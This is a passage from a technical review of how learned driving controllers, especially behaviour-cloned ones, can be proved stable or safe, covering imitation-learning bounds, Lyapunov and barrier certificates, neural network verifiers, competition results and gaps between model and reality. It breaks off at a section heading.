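The proof uses two systems that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Each has its own demonstrator, who keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that always outputs zero would be stable in both, but it would imitate badly. Any smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of them. This holds for any learning algorithm, including inverse reinforcement learning, provided the learner can't experiment with the system. In the researchers' simulation of such a task, outputting zeros or random noise eventually beat every learned policy, because the errors from zeros and noise didn't accumulate.

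This is a worst case, and most driving tasks are probably kinder. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify conditions that bring back good bounds. If the learned policy keeps the system stable, the extra cost is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L)\times \text{total training error}$$

where disturbances shrink by a factor $\rho$ per step after an initial amplification of at most $C$, and $L$ limits how sharply the policy reacts to a change of state. With $C = 2$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the multiplier is 60, however long the drive. If the dynamics are known and the demonstrator keeps them stable, a designer can get this condition by searching only among stabilising policies, though the search may be slow. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator is smooth and stabilising.

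The two-system construction does not apply to more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, and these policies did better in the simulation. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

The first of these conditions is a closed-loop property of the finished policy. Someone has to prove it before the bound applies, so a theorem about imitation can't replace verification here. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfect copy of the expert would drift into new situations, because the model of the system is never exact and the real world adds disturbances. The paper combines a training loss that penalises the errors most likely to grow with a separate low-level controller that counteracts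 the disturbances.

### A steering network with a stability certificate

Requiring a proof of stability during training is one way to get a stable learned policy. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, training a network to replace the model predictive controller that steered a small car on an indoor track.

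The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that has to fall at every step. Theirs is $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $x$ contains the car's sideways error, its heading error and the rates at which the two change. A linear model predicts the next state from the current state and the steering angle. The only nonlinear parts of the network are its activation functions, whose slope always lies between 0 and 1. That fact yields an inequality linking the input and output of each neuron. Combining these inequalities with the car model reduces the whole claim to a condition on one matrix, whose eigenvalues must all be negative. (The next section explains how tools check such certificates for other kinds of controller.)

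During training, a penalty rises steeply as the largest eigenvalue approaches zero. If an update still produces a policy without a certificate, the algorithm searches for a nearby policy that has one or keeps the previous policy. Only certified policies may drive the car to collect DAgger data, and the original controller can intervene.

All six trained networks passed. The best had a typical (root-mean-square) sideways error of 3.9 cm, slightly better than the 4.2 cm of the controller it had learned from. A plain clone's error was 5.7 cm. The network that copied the steering angle most closely, with an average difference of 1.8°, had a larger sideways error than the best network, at 4.7 cm.

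The certificate applies to a network that receives the four error states, but the network on the car has eight inputs, which include the speed, the previous steering command and the curvature of the track ahead, but only two of the four error states. The certified model also assumes small angles, a constant speed and tyre forces proportional to slip, and it leaves out the steering limit of 28°. Such assumptions are fairly harmless at 0.15 m/s, the speed at which the car drove, but they would need checking again at motorway speed. Stability means only that errors eventually shrink to zero, so a further calculation is needed to bound how far the car may swing out before they do.

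### Learning from counterexamples

*Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) presents an algorithm that searches for failures during training. A learner proposes a policy, and a verifier looks for a start state from which the policy never reaches the goal. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm follows the failed trajectory to a state where the demonstrator would reject the policy's action. It adds this state and the demonstrator's answer to the data, and the learner proposes a new policy that fits all the answers so far.

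The demonstrator is again a model predictive controller, but it answers with a set of acceptable actions instead of a single one:

$$U_\lambda(x) = \{\,u : \nabla V(x)\cdot F(x,u) \le \lambda\,\nabla V(x)\cdot F(x,u^*)\,\}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the cost the demonstrator still expects to incur from state $x$, $F$ gives the rate at which the state changes, and $u^*$ is the demonstrator's own action. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an action is acceptable if it reduces the remaining cost at least a tenth as fast as the demonstrator's action would. A policy that chooses an acceptable action in every state outside the goal provably reaches the goal. The policy can therefore be much simpler than the demonstrator and differ from it almost everywhere.

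In one case study, a car moving at about 10 m/s starts up to 2 m to the side of its line and has to return to within 0.1 m of it. The loop found a simple linear rule for steering and acceleration after 16 demonstrations. Stabilising a model of a thrust-driven aircraft wing was harder and took 46 demonstrations. When the researchers gave the learner too limited a set of functions for the wing, the loop stopped after 20 rounds and reported failure, which is more useful than returning a policy that doesn't work. The researchers also used ordinary regression to fit policies to between 10 and 1,000 recorded runs, and each of these policies failed from at least one start state.

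In the case studies, the paper's "formally-verified" policies were checked by searching for counterexamples. Verifying nonlinear systems is undecidable in general, so the researchers ran a million simulations from random start states and a thousand targeted searches, and declared a policy "likely correct" if none of them found a failure. If the random starts are independent, a million clean runs put the failure rate below about five in a million with 99% confidence. This is a strong statistical guarantee for the model, but not a proof. The premise about the demonstrator also rests on tests, because the researchers adjusted its cost function by trial and error until the cost fell along every sampled run. The theorems' guarantees would hold if the same loop used a sound verifier and a demonstrator whose cost function had been proved to satisfy the premise.

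### Safety steps during training

Cao and Borrelli wanted their racing network to be safe without a filter at run time. Their method follows each imitation step with up to eight safety steps. In a safety step, the filter computes the nearest acceptable action for each state in a sample, and training moves the network's outputs towards those actions. The demonstrator for this experiment was the unfiltered controller, which was fast but had violations in 31 of 120 episodes.

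| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller without filter | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
| Controller with filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Clone of the controller without filter | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Clone of the controller with filter | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Clone with safety steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

So the safest clone came from an unsafe demonstrator, and it lost no speed.

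The fall from 15% to 1% is a large improvement, but the seven remaining violations are counterexamples to any claim that these policies are safe from every start. They came from two of the six networks trained this way. The other four completed 120 episodes each without a violation, but for each network this shows only that the failure rate is at most 3.8%, with 99% confidence.

The paper includes a theorem that the network's actions on the training states approach the safe set if each safety step moves the outputs consistently in the right direction. The theorem doesn't cover states between the training states or states that the car reaches later. Its conditions also fail in the racing task. The filter would have changed the action in only 6 to 7.5% of the sampled states, and about nine-tenths of each correction affected states that needed no correction. The filter was also approximate and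 chose among 57 candidate actions.

The benefit seems to have come mostly from the data. Cao and Borrelli trained plain clones from scratch on the recordings from one run with safety steps. These clones had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for clones trained on the recordings from an ordinary run. A policy that drives more safely early in training visits more useful states for the demonstrator to label. This is a good reason to use the method, but the method doesn't yield a proof, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback.

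### What a human demonstrator lacks

Every demonstrator in the last three subsections was an algorithm. Using human demonstrators instead would weaken some of the methods more than others.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' loop would lose the most with a human expert, because it needs a formula. A driver can show which action they would take, but not how quickly each alternative would reduce the remaining cost. The learner would then have only single actions to match instead of a set of acceptable ones, as in the regression that failed every time. (Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate a cost function from human data, and a later section covers counterexample-guided versions.) Each answer in the loop also permanently rules out all policies that disagree with it, so one careless answer from a person could eliminate every correct policy.

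The number of queries can be manageable for a human expert. The loop needed only 16 and 46 demonstrations. In the kart experiment, 15 laps of about 1,000 images each, at five images a second, come to 50 minutes of human steering. A person could do that in an afternoon, but could not come close to the millions of rounds in DAgger's guarantee. Querying the expert safely is harder. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) notes that expert interventions in a real system can be expensive, slow or safety-critical. The most informative answers concern the moments just before a crash, and collecting them on a real road means letting an unfinished policy drive into those moments. A simulator avoids this danger, but it must reproduce those moments accurately.

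Nobody has a stability proof for a human driver either, so the guarantee for widely spread demonstrations doesn't apply, because it assumes a smooth demonstrator who keeps the system stable. This is true even though thousands of different drivers probably cover more situations than one optimal controller does. The certificate of Vu and colleagues, like other proofs about a finished network, would work just as well for a network trained on a person's steering, though erratic steering might make it harder to find a network that passes. The certificate still needs a model of the car's motion, which is easy to write for one car on an empty track. For a car following another, the model also has to include what the driver in front might do.

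## How is a neural network controller proved safe?

The methods for verifying a finished network are the same however it was trained. Most of the networks in the examples below were trained by copying an algorithm or by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a reward. The next section covers networks that learned from driving data. This section starts with one-step properties because the closed-loop methods reuse the same techniques at every step of a drive.

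### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A network with two such neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that the output $y$ is never negative. The property is true, but not every method can prove it.

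Interval bound propagation is the method that takes the least computation. It pushes the range of each quantity through the network, one layer at a time. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[0, 2]$, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so $h_2$ lies in $[0, 1]$. Subtracting the largest $h_2$ from the smallest $h_1$ gives −1, and the full output range is $[-1, 2]$. This range is sound, since it contains every possible output, but it doesn't prove the property. It is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs. An output of −1 would need $h_1 = 0$, which requires both inputs to be 0, and $h_2 = 1$, which requires $x_1 = 1$.

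Linear relaxation keeps that fact by bounding each neuron with straight lines in $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first neuron needs no approximation. Its input is never negative, so $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ exactly. The second neuron's input $z = x_1 - x_2$ can have either sign, and over the range from −1 to 1 the line $(z+1)/2$ never falls below $\text{ReLU}(z)$. Putting this line in place of $h_2$ gives

$$y \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \ge -\frac{1}{2}$$

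This halves the error but still doesn't prove the property.

### Exact encodings and branch and bound

An exact method has to represent the bend in the ReLU. Mixed-integer programming, a standard technique in optimisation, does this with a variable $\delta$ that may only be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, four inequalities describe its output $h$ completely:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

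The constraints force $h = z$ when $\delta = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. A solver then searches for the smallest possible $y$ and finds 0. If $\delta$ could be a fraction, the problem would become the linear relaxation again. For example, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, $\delta = 0.5$ allows $h_2 = 0.5$, which gives $y = -0.5$, although the real neuron outputs 0.

A satisfiability solver takes the same problem, written as a logical formula, and searches for an input in the permitted range that gives $y < 0$. Any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that $y \geq 0$ throughout the range.

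Branch and bound combines exactness with cheap bounds. It computes a bound first and splits the problem only where the bound is too loose. In the example, the tool splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and the output is $2x_2$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and the output is $x_1 + x_2$.

Neither can be negative, so the property holds for every input.

A tool can also split the input range into smaller boxes, which works well for networks with few inputs. With interval bounds and boxes of side 0.01, it would prove that $y$ never falls below −0.01, which is enough if the engineer can accept that small margin. However small the boxes, this method would never prove $y \ge 0$, because the output is exactly 0 along the whole edge where $x_2 = 0$ and any error in the bound there makes the proof fail.

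The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The car-following network in the ARCH competition has 100 neurons, which allows up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of active and inactive neurons. A verifier can skip most of them because many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input range, and a good bound on one branch settles every combination beneath it.

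*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest for tools that check networks in isolation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The lower line of each relaxation can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. It also takes each split into account when computing the bounds. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, uses a technique from satisfiability solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records that combination to avoid exploring it again.

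### What NP-completeness means in practice

Sasaki and colleagues cite the result that neural network verification is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, the NP-complete problem is the search for a counterexample, which means deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to a problem in NP. Here, once we know which neurons are active, only a linear program remains, which is easy to solve.

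The problem is also at least as hard as 3-SAT, the puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. A ReLU network can encode such a puzzle by using an input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The expression $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractions. For the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", the neuron $\text{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes all these expressions zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

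This describes the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. VNN-COMP includes 100 puzzles encoded in roughly this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them in 2026. A better-known benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify their properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

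A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to resist small changes to the image and the other to resist larger ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 properties per network. It ran out of time on 14% of them for the network trained on small changes and 1.3% for the one trained on larger changes.

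NP-completeness also does not rule out fast tools that are sound but incomplete. Interval bounds, for example, take only a little longer to compute than the network's output, even for a very large network.

### Following a set of states through a drive

A tool can prove a closed-loop property by computing the reachable set step by step. It starts with a set of states, bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in that set, and works out where the equations of motion could take the system under those commands. The result becomes the starting set for the next step. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period covered. The sets must also cover the time between commands, when a car could still hit something.

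Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so tools use over-approximations, which are larger sets of a convenient shape. Small errors in them can grow quickly. Suppose a car is $x$ metres to the side of its lane's centre line and the policy commands a correction of half that distance:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5\,x$$

If $x$ starts anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, it lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ one step later. But a tool that bounds the two terms separately gets $[-1, 1]$ for the first and $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for the second, which combine to $[-1.5, 1.5]$. This larger set includes the impossible case where a car a metre to the left receives the correction meant for a car a metre to the right. The tool starts the next step from this set and repeats the error.

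The tool can avoid this problem by tracking where each quantity came from. If it writes the start state as $x = \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ in $[-1, 1]$, both terms contain the same $\varepsilon$ and the result is exactly $0.5\,\varepsilon$. For a real network, the tool must also add an error term for the relaxed neurons. The last column of the table assumes that this error is at most 5 cm per step.

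| Steps | True range | Terms treated as independent | Terms linked, 5 cm error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m | ±0.55 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m | ±0.33 m |
| 5 | ±3 cm | ±7.6 m | ±13 cm |
| 10 | ±1 mm | ±58 m | ±10 cm |

After ten steps, the car could be off the motorway according to the careless calculation, but it is within 10 cm of the centre line according to the careful one. The error in the careful calculation stays small only because the policy halves every deviation.

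The tools in the ARCH competition use more flexible shapes to keep these links. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in variables like $\varepsilon$. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial in the start state plus an interval for the remaining error. When that isn't precise enough, they split the start set and verify the pieces separately.

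Splitting takes a lot of computation in higher dimensions. One ARCH benchmark is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, six of them uncertain at the start. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, even when checking them in parallel. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a start set a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables.

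The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. In another benchmark, two networks with the same architecture steer a robot around an obstacle. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, so that nearby states would lead to similar commands. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and just over 2 seconds for the second. This is probably the competition's most useful practical finding for someone cloning a human driver, since set-based training also exists for supervised learning.

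### Certificates that cover unlimited time

A step-by-step calculation covers only the seconds that the tool computes, unless a later set fits inside an earlier one. A certificate function removes this time limit because it allows a proof of safety by induction.

A barrier function $B$ assigns a number to each state. It proves safety if it meets three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every start state.
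- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- Whenever $B(x) \le 0$, the next state also has $B \le 0$.

The system starts on the safe side, and no step can take it to the unsafe side. For the car that halves its offset at each step, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works if the car leaves the lane when it is more than a metre from the centre line. The value of $B$ at the next state is $0.25x^2 - 1$, which can't be positive if $x^2 \le 1$.

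A Lyapunov function, like the one in the steering network's certificate, proves stability. For the car that halves its offset, $V(x) = x^2$ works because it is zero only on the centre line and each step divides it by four.

The third condition for a barrier and the decrease condition for a Lyapunov function involve only one step of the system. A tool for one-step properties can therefore check a closed-loop claim if engineers combine the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate into one large network. A counterexample would be a state from which $V$ does not decrease.

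VNN-COMP includes such a benchmark for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 problems covers a ring of states with $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, which leaves out the target, where $V$ is already at its minimum. The combined network has only 275 parameters, but just two tools solved the benchmark in 2026, each proving 68 problems and refuting the other 12. No other tool proved any. A second benchmark tests barrier-like conditions over a system's entire bounded state space, instead of around selected points. It has 12 networks with two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters. The three best tools each proved the conditions for six networks and refuted them for the other six.

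Researchers must first find the certificate. They often train a second network for this purpose, use the verifier to find states where that network fails, and retrain it on those states. If the search doesn't find a certificate, the policy may still be safe.

### Proving the physics once

Reachable sets and trained certificates depend on particular numbers. Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, can prove a statement for all values of a symbol at once. Its typical claim has the form

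$$\textit{start} \Rightarrow \big[(\textit{control};\ \textit{motion})^*\big]\ \textit{safe}$$

The proof shows that if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller chooses an action and the system then moves. A differential equation describes the motion, such as "distance shrinks at rate $v$ and speed changes at rate $a$". A person supplies the main ideas of the proof, and a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X checks every step.

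Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead. It can brake at $b$, accelerate at up to $A$, and make a new decision every $T$ seconds. The key idea is an invariant, a condition that every round preserves. Here it is $v^2 \le 2bd$, which means the car could still stop in time. Accelerating for one more period preserves the invariant if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A T^2}{2} + T v\right)$$

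and if the distance is shorter, the car must brake at $b$ or harder. At 30 m/s, with $b = 4$ m/s², $A = 2$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ s, the threshold is about 117 m.

The proof covers any controller, whether or not it is a neural network, that brakes when the inequality fails and otherwise keeps to the acceleration limit. An engineer then has to verify only a one-step property of the learned policy: the network commands braking of at least $b$ whenever the obstacle is closer than the threshold. The theorem prover has already checked the physics, which the engineer would otherwise have to work out by hand.

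This division of labour looks like the most promising approach for car-following policies, since the network can be large without making the physics any harder. It works only where somebody can state the control rule. The threshold also contains $v^2$, and until recently the competition's standard file format couldn't express such conditions directly. In 2026 the organisers introduced a new version that allows nonlinear conditions. That year's competition included 50 nonlinear properties of an adaptive cruise control network, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

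### How large a system can the tools handle?

A racing-car study shows how difficult sensor data made safety proofs in 2019. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train networks to steer a one-tenth-scale car through hallways with right-angled turns. The input was a lidar scan, a fan of laser distance measurements. The claim was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range, would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, enough time for one turn.

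A real scan from this car has 1,081 rays, and the verification tool Verisig could handle about 40. Even with 41 rays, it had to divide the start range into 100 pieces of 0.2 cm. Each piece took more than three hours on average, and two hadn't finished after a day. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the time. The lidar model took most of it, because an uncertain position means one ray might hit any of several walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

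Tools for verifying single networks have improved greatly since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 it had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

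The table compares the sizes of some networks from the 2026 competitions.

| Network | Inputs | Size | Claim | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 5 | 13,000 parameters | One-step | All 186 problems settled |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million parameters | One-step, around single images | All 18 problems proved |
| Quadrotor with Lyapunov function | 6 | 275 parameters | Closed-loop, by certificate | All 80 problems settled |
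| ARCH controllers | Up to 12 | Up to about 1,000 neurons | Closed-loop, by reachable sets | Most settled, spacecraft docking still open |

The VGG16 proofs are less impressive than the network's 138 million parameters make them seem, because each proof covers only slight changes to some or all of the pixels of one photograph, and the network runs only once. A controller has to be safe over a range of physical situations, and its errors affect its later inputs. One ARCH controller makes 500 decisions to balance a pole on a cart for 10 seconds. CORA was the only tool to verify it, and only after shrinking the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each dimension.

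Closed-loop verification also seems to be progressing more slowly. The ARCH organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same proofs, refutations and unknowns for all four tools as in 2025. The clearest gain was in speed, as JuliaReach cut its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues say the docking problem is difficult because of its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's distance from its target. JuliaReach could complete the proof only for half the original range of starting speeds.

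Verification tools have bugs too. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT still had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one and Vibecheck had none.

Some errors in verification tools may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark of small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may simply be better at these problems, but the benchmark excludes cases where an attack found a counterexample, and its creators warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

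### The gap between model and reality

Even a flawless proof applies only to the model. The smallest difference between the model and the real system is that most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while a computer rounds them. Of the 50 cruise control properties, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other tools refuted 17. That adds up to 51, so at least one property received both a proof and a counterexample. All three tools got full points because the rules tolerate a counterexample whose output misses the forbidden range by up to 0.0001. For a car, a safety margin larger than the rounding error deals with such cases.

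Whether a controller meets its specification can depend on how often it acts. One of the behaviour-cloned ARCH controllers swings a pendulum towards the upright position and sends a new command every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum enters its target range in time. immrax modelled the same network as reacting continuously and found a run in which the pendulum enters the range too late.

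The equations of motion can be wrong as well. The quadrotor benchmark replaces them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which is easier for the tools to handle. The 68 proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and would carry over to the original equations only if someone also bounded the difference between the two.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the gap between the model and reality by letting their racing car drive in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. They ran 12 networks that each used 21 lidar rays, and Verisig had verified seven of these networks. Each network drove ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway.

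| Networks | Safe runs, reflections mostly covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

These runs counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3 m distance in the proof. If the model had been correct, the verified networks would never have crashed. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the hallway resembles the model. But the unverified networks did just as well under those conditions, so the runs don't show that the proofs made a difference.

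In the unmodified hallway, five of the verified networks were safe in 9 of 10 runs. The other two were safe in 0 and 2 of 10. Verisig had to split the start range into finer pieces for those two, which suggests that they were more sensitive to small changes in their inputs. But they were also trained with a different algorithm, so sensitivity may not fully explain their poor results.

Lidar errors caused the crashes. When a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports that nothing is there, but in the model, every ray returned the correct distance. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. Three verified networks tested this way stayed safe in 24%, 75% and 83% of runs. If the model had included the fault, a verifier would have had to reject all three. They also tried to train a network that could cope with the missing rays,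 but none of their training methods produced one.

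## Which neural networks that learned driving from examples have been verified?

The racing networks that crashed in the real hallway had learned by trial and error. Researchers have proved less about networks trained on examples of driving, and most of what they have proved concerns one output at a time. The closest anyone has come to verifying an imitation of human drivers is probably a small motorway network from 2017. (The next section covers a cruise controller learned as an automaton, which isn't a neural network.)

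### A motorway predictor with 84 inputs

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, verified a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways speed and forward acceleration. The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, which can represent a driver who might change lanes or stay in lane.

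The property applies to a single step and requires that, whenever a vehicle is on the left, the mean of the distribution must not be a large speed to the left. The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of this risky behaviour. They then encoded each network as a mixed-integer program and used a solver to find the largest mean speed towards the other vehicle.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Largest mean speed to the left | Solver time |
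|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | No maximum found; proved never above 3 m/s | Timed out; 3.1 hours for the 3 m/s proof |

All the networks learned from the same data, but the worst maximum is more than four times the best. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the networks with 20 and 25 neurons per layer are at opposite ends of the range.

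Two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes have about 1.5 m between them. A sideways speed of 0.47 m/s closes that gap in about 3 seconds, and 2.11 m/s closes it in 0.7 seconds. An ordinary lane change of 3.5 m in five seconds averages 0.7 m/s, so the 3 m/s limit for the largest network excludes very little and would allow the car to swerve into a car beside it in half a second.

Because the limit applies to the mean, a network can also meet it while giving some weight to a dangerous action. A distribution that gives 10% weight to moving left at 3 m/s and 90% to staying in the lane has a mean of 0.3 m/s, which is lower than every maximum in the table. A car that picked its actions at random from this distribution would move left at 3 m/s one time in ten.

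The predictor probably learned from human drivers, but the evidence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues credit it to an earlier project by Lenz and others but don't name the recordings used to train it. In *Learning Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Driver Behavior Models from Urban Scenarios*, Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues list Lenz's work among models that learn drivers' behaviour from data, but they don't name its dataset either.

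### Why clean data did not settle the property

Cheng and colleagues were surprised that some of their networks broke the property although the data contained no violation. A toy version with two yes-or-no inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the recordings contain three kinds of situation:

- With no slow car ahead and nobody on the left, drivers stay in their lane.
- With a slow car ahead and nobody on the left, they move left at 1 m/s.
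- With no slow car ahead and somebody on the left, they stay in their lane.

The rule "move left at 1 m/s if there is a slow car ahead" fits every recording exactly, so its training error is zero. The recordings are clean, but they don't include the fourth situation, in which there is a slow car ahead and another vehicle on the left. The policy is unsafe because it would steer into that vehicle.

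With 84 inputs, most combinations of values are missing from any recording. A solver searches all the combinations in the permitted range, including ones that no driver has encountered and perhaps some that can't occur on a road. Some of the maxima in the table could therefore come from impossible situations. The data check still helps by removing bad examples, but it doesn't constrain the network's behavior between the good ones.

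Checking what is missing from the data also helps. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a tool that measures how well a dataset covers different conditions. Forty yes-or-no conditions have about a trillion combinations, so the tool checks only whether every pair of conditions occurs together somewhere in the data. It would detect the missing pair in the toy example, but it could miss a gap that involves three conditions at once.

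The same toolkit can verify a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. The network receives a list of up to ten detected vehicles, and the one-step property is that it never chooses an empty slot, which is easy to state because the input is a list. The paper shows how to pose the problem but doesn't report whether the network satisfies the property. According to the paper, a proprietary version of the toolkit helped improve a motorway driving component developed by Audi.

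### A closed-loop test of two motorway networks

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses differential dynamic logic to reduce the safety of a whole drive to a one-step property, for a car following another in a single lane. Its two networks are a comparison case because they learned by reinforcement learning in the highway-env simulator, without a demonstrator.

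The theorem prover established which actions in each state keep the cars from ever colliding, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can at any moment and the follower's reaction time and braking force vary within set limits. A second tool, NCubeV, then searched for every region of states in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

It found 14,917 such regions for the first network in 3.6 hours. Simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The network hadn't learned to brake in time because cars in the simulator rarely stop suddenly.

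The researchers then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where emergency stops were common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking leader, which puts its failure rate in such runs below 0.5% with 99% confidence. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from these regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking leader. Apparently, the random tests had almost never started in these regions.

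The simulator caused some of the crashes. In 221 cases, the cars collided even when the follower braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator moves cars forward in short steps, and these collisions disappeared when the researchers made the steps shorter. In almost all of these cases, however, the network's own action still caused a crash.

Like the first network, a network trained to imitate human motorway drivers would probably have unsafe regions, because real drivers also seldom make emergency stops. More hours of ordinary traffic would add few examples of such stops.

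Neither network passed verification, but the same theorem also yields a shield that restricts a network to safe actions. When the leader braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the shield and in none with it.

### A safety layer for imitated human drivers

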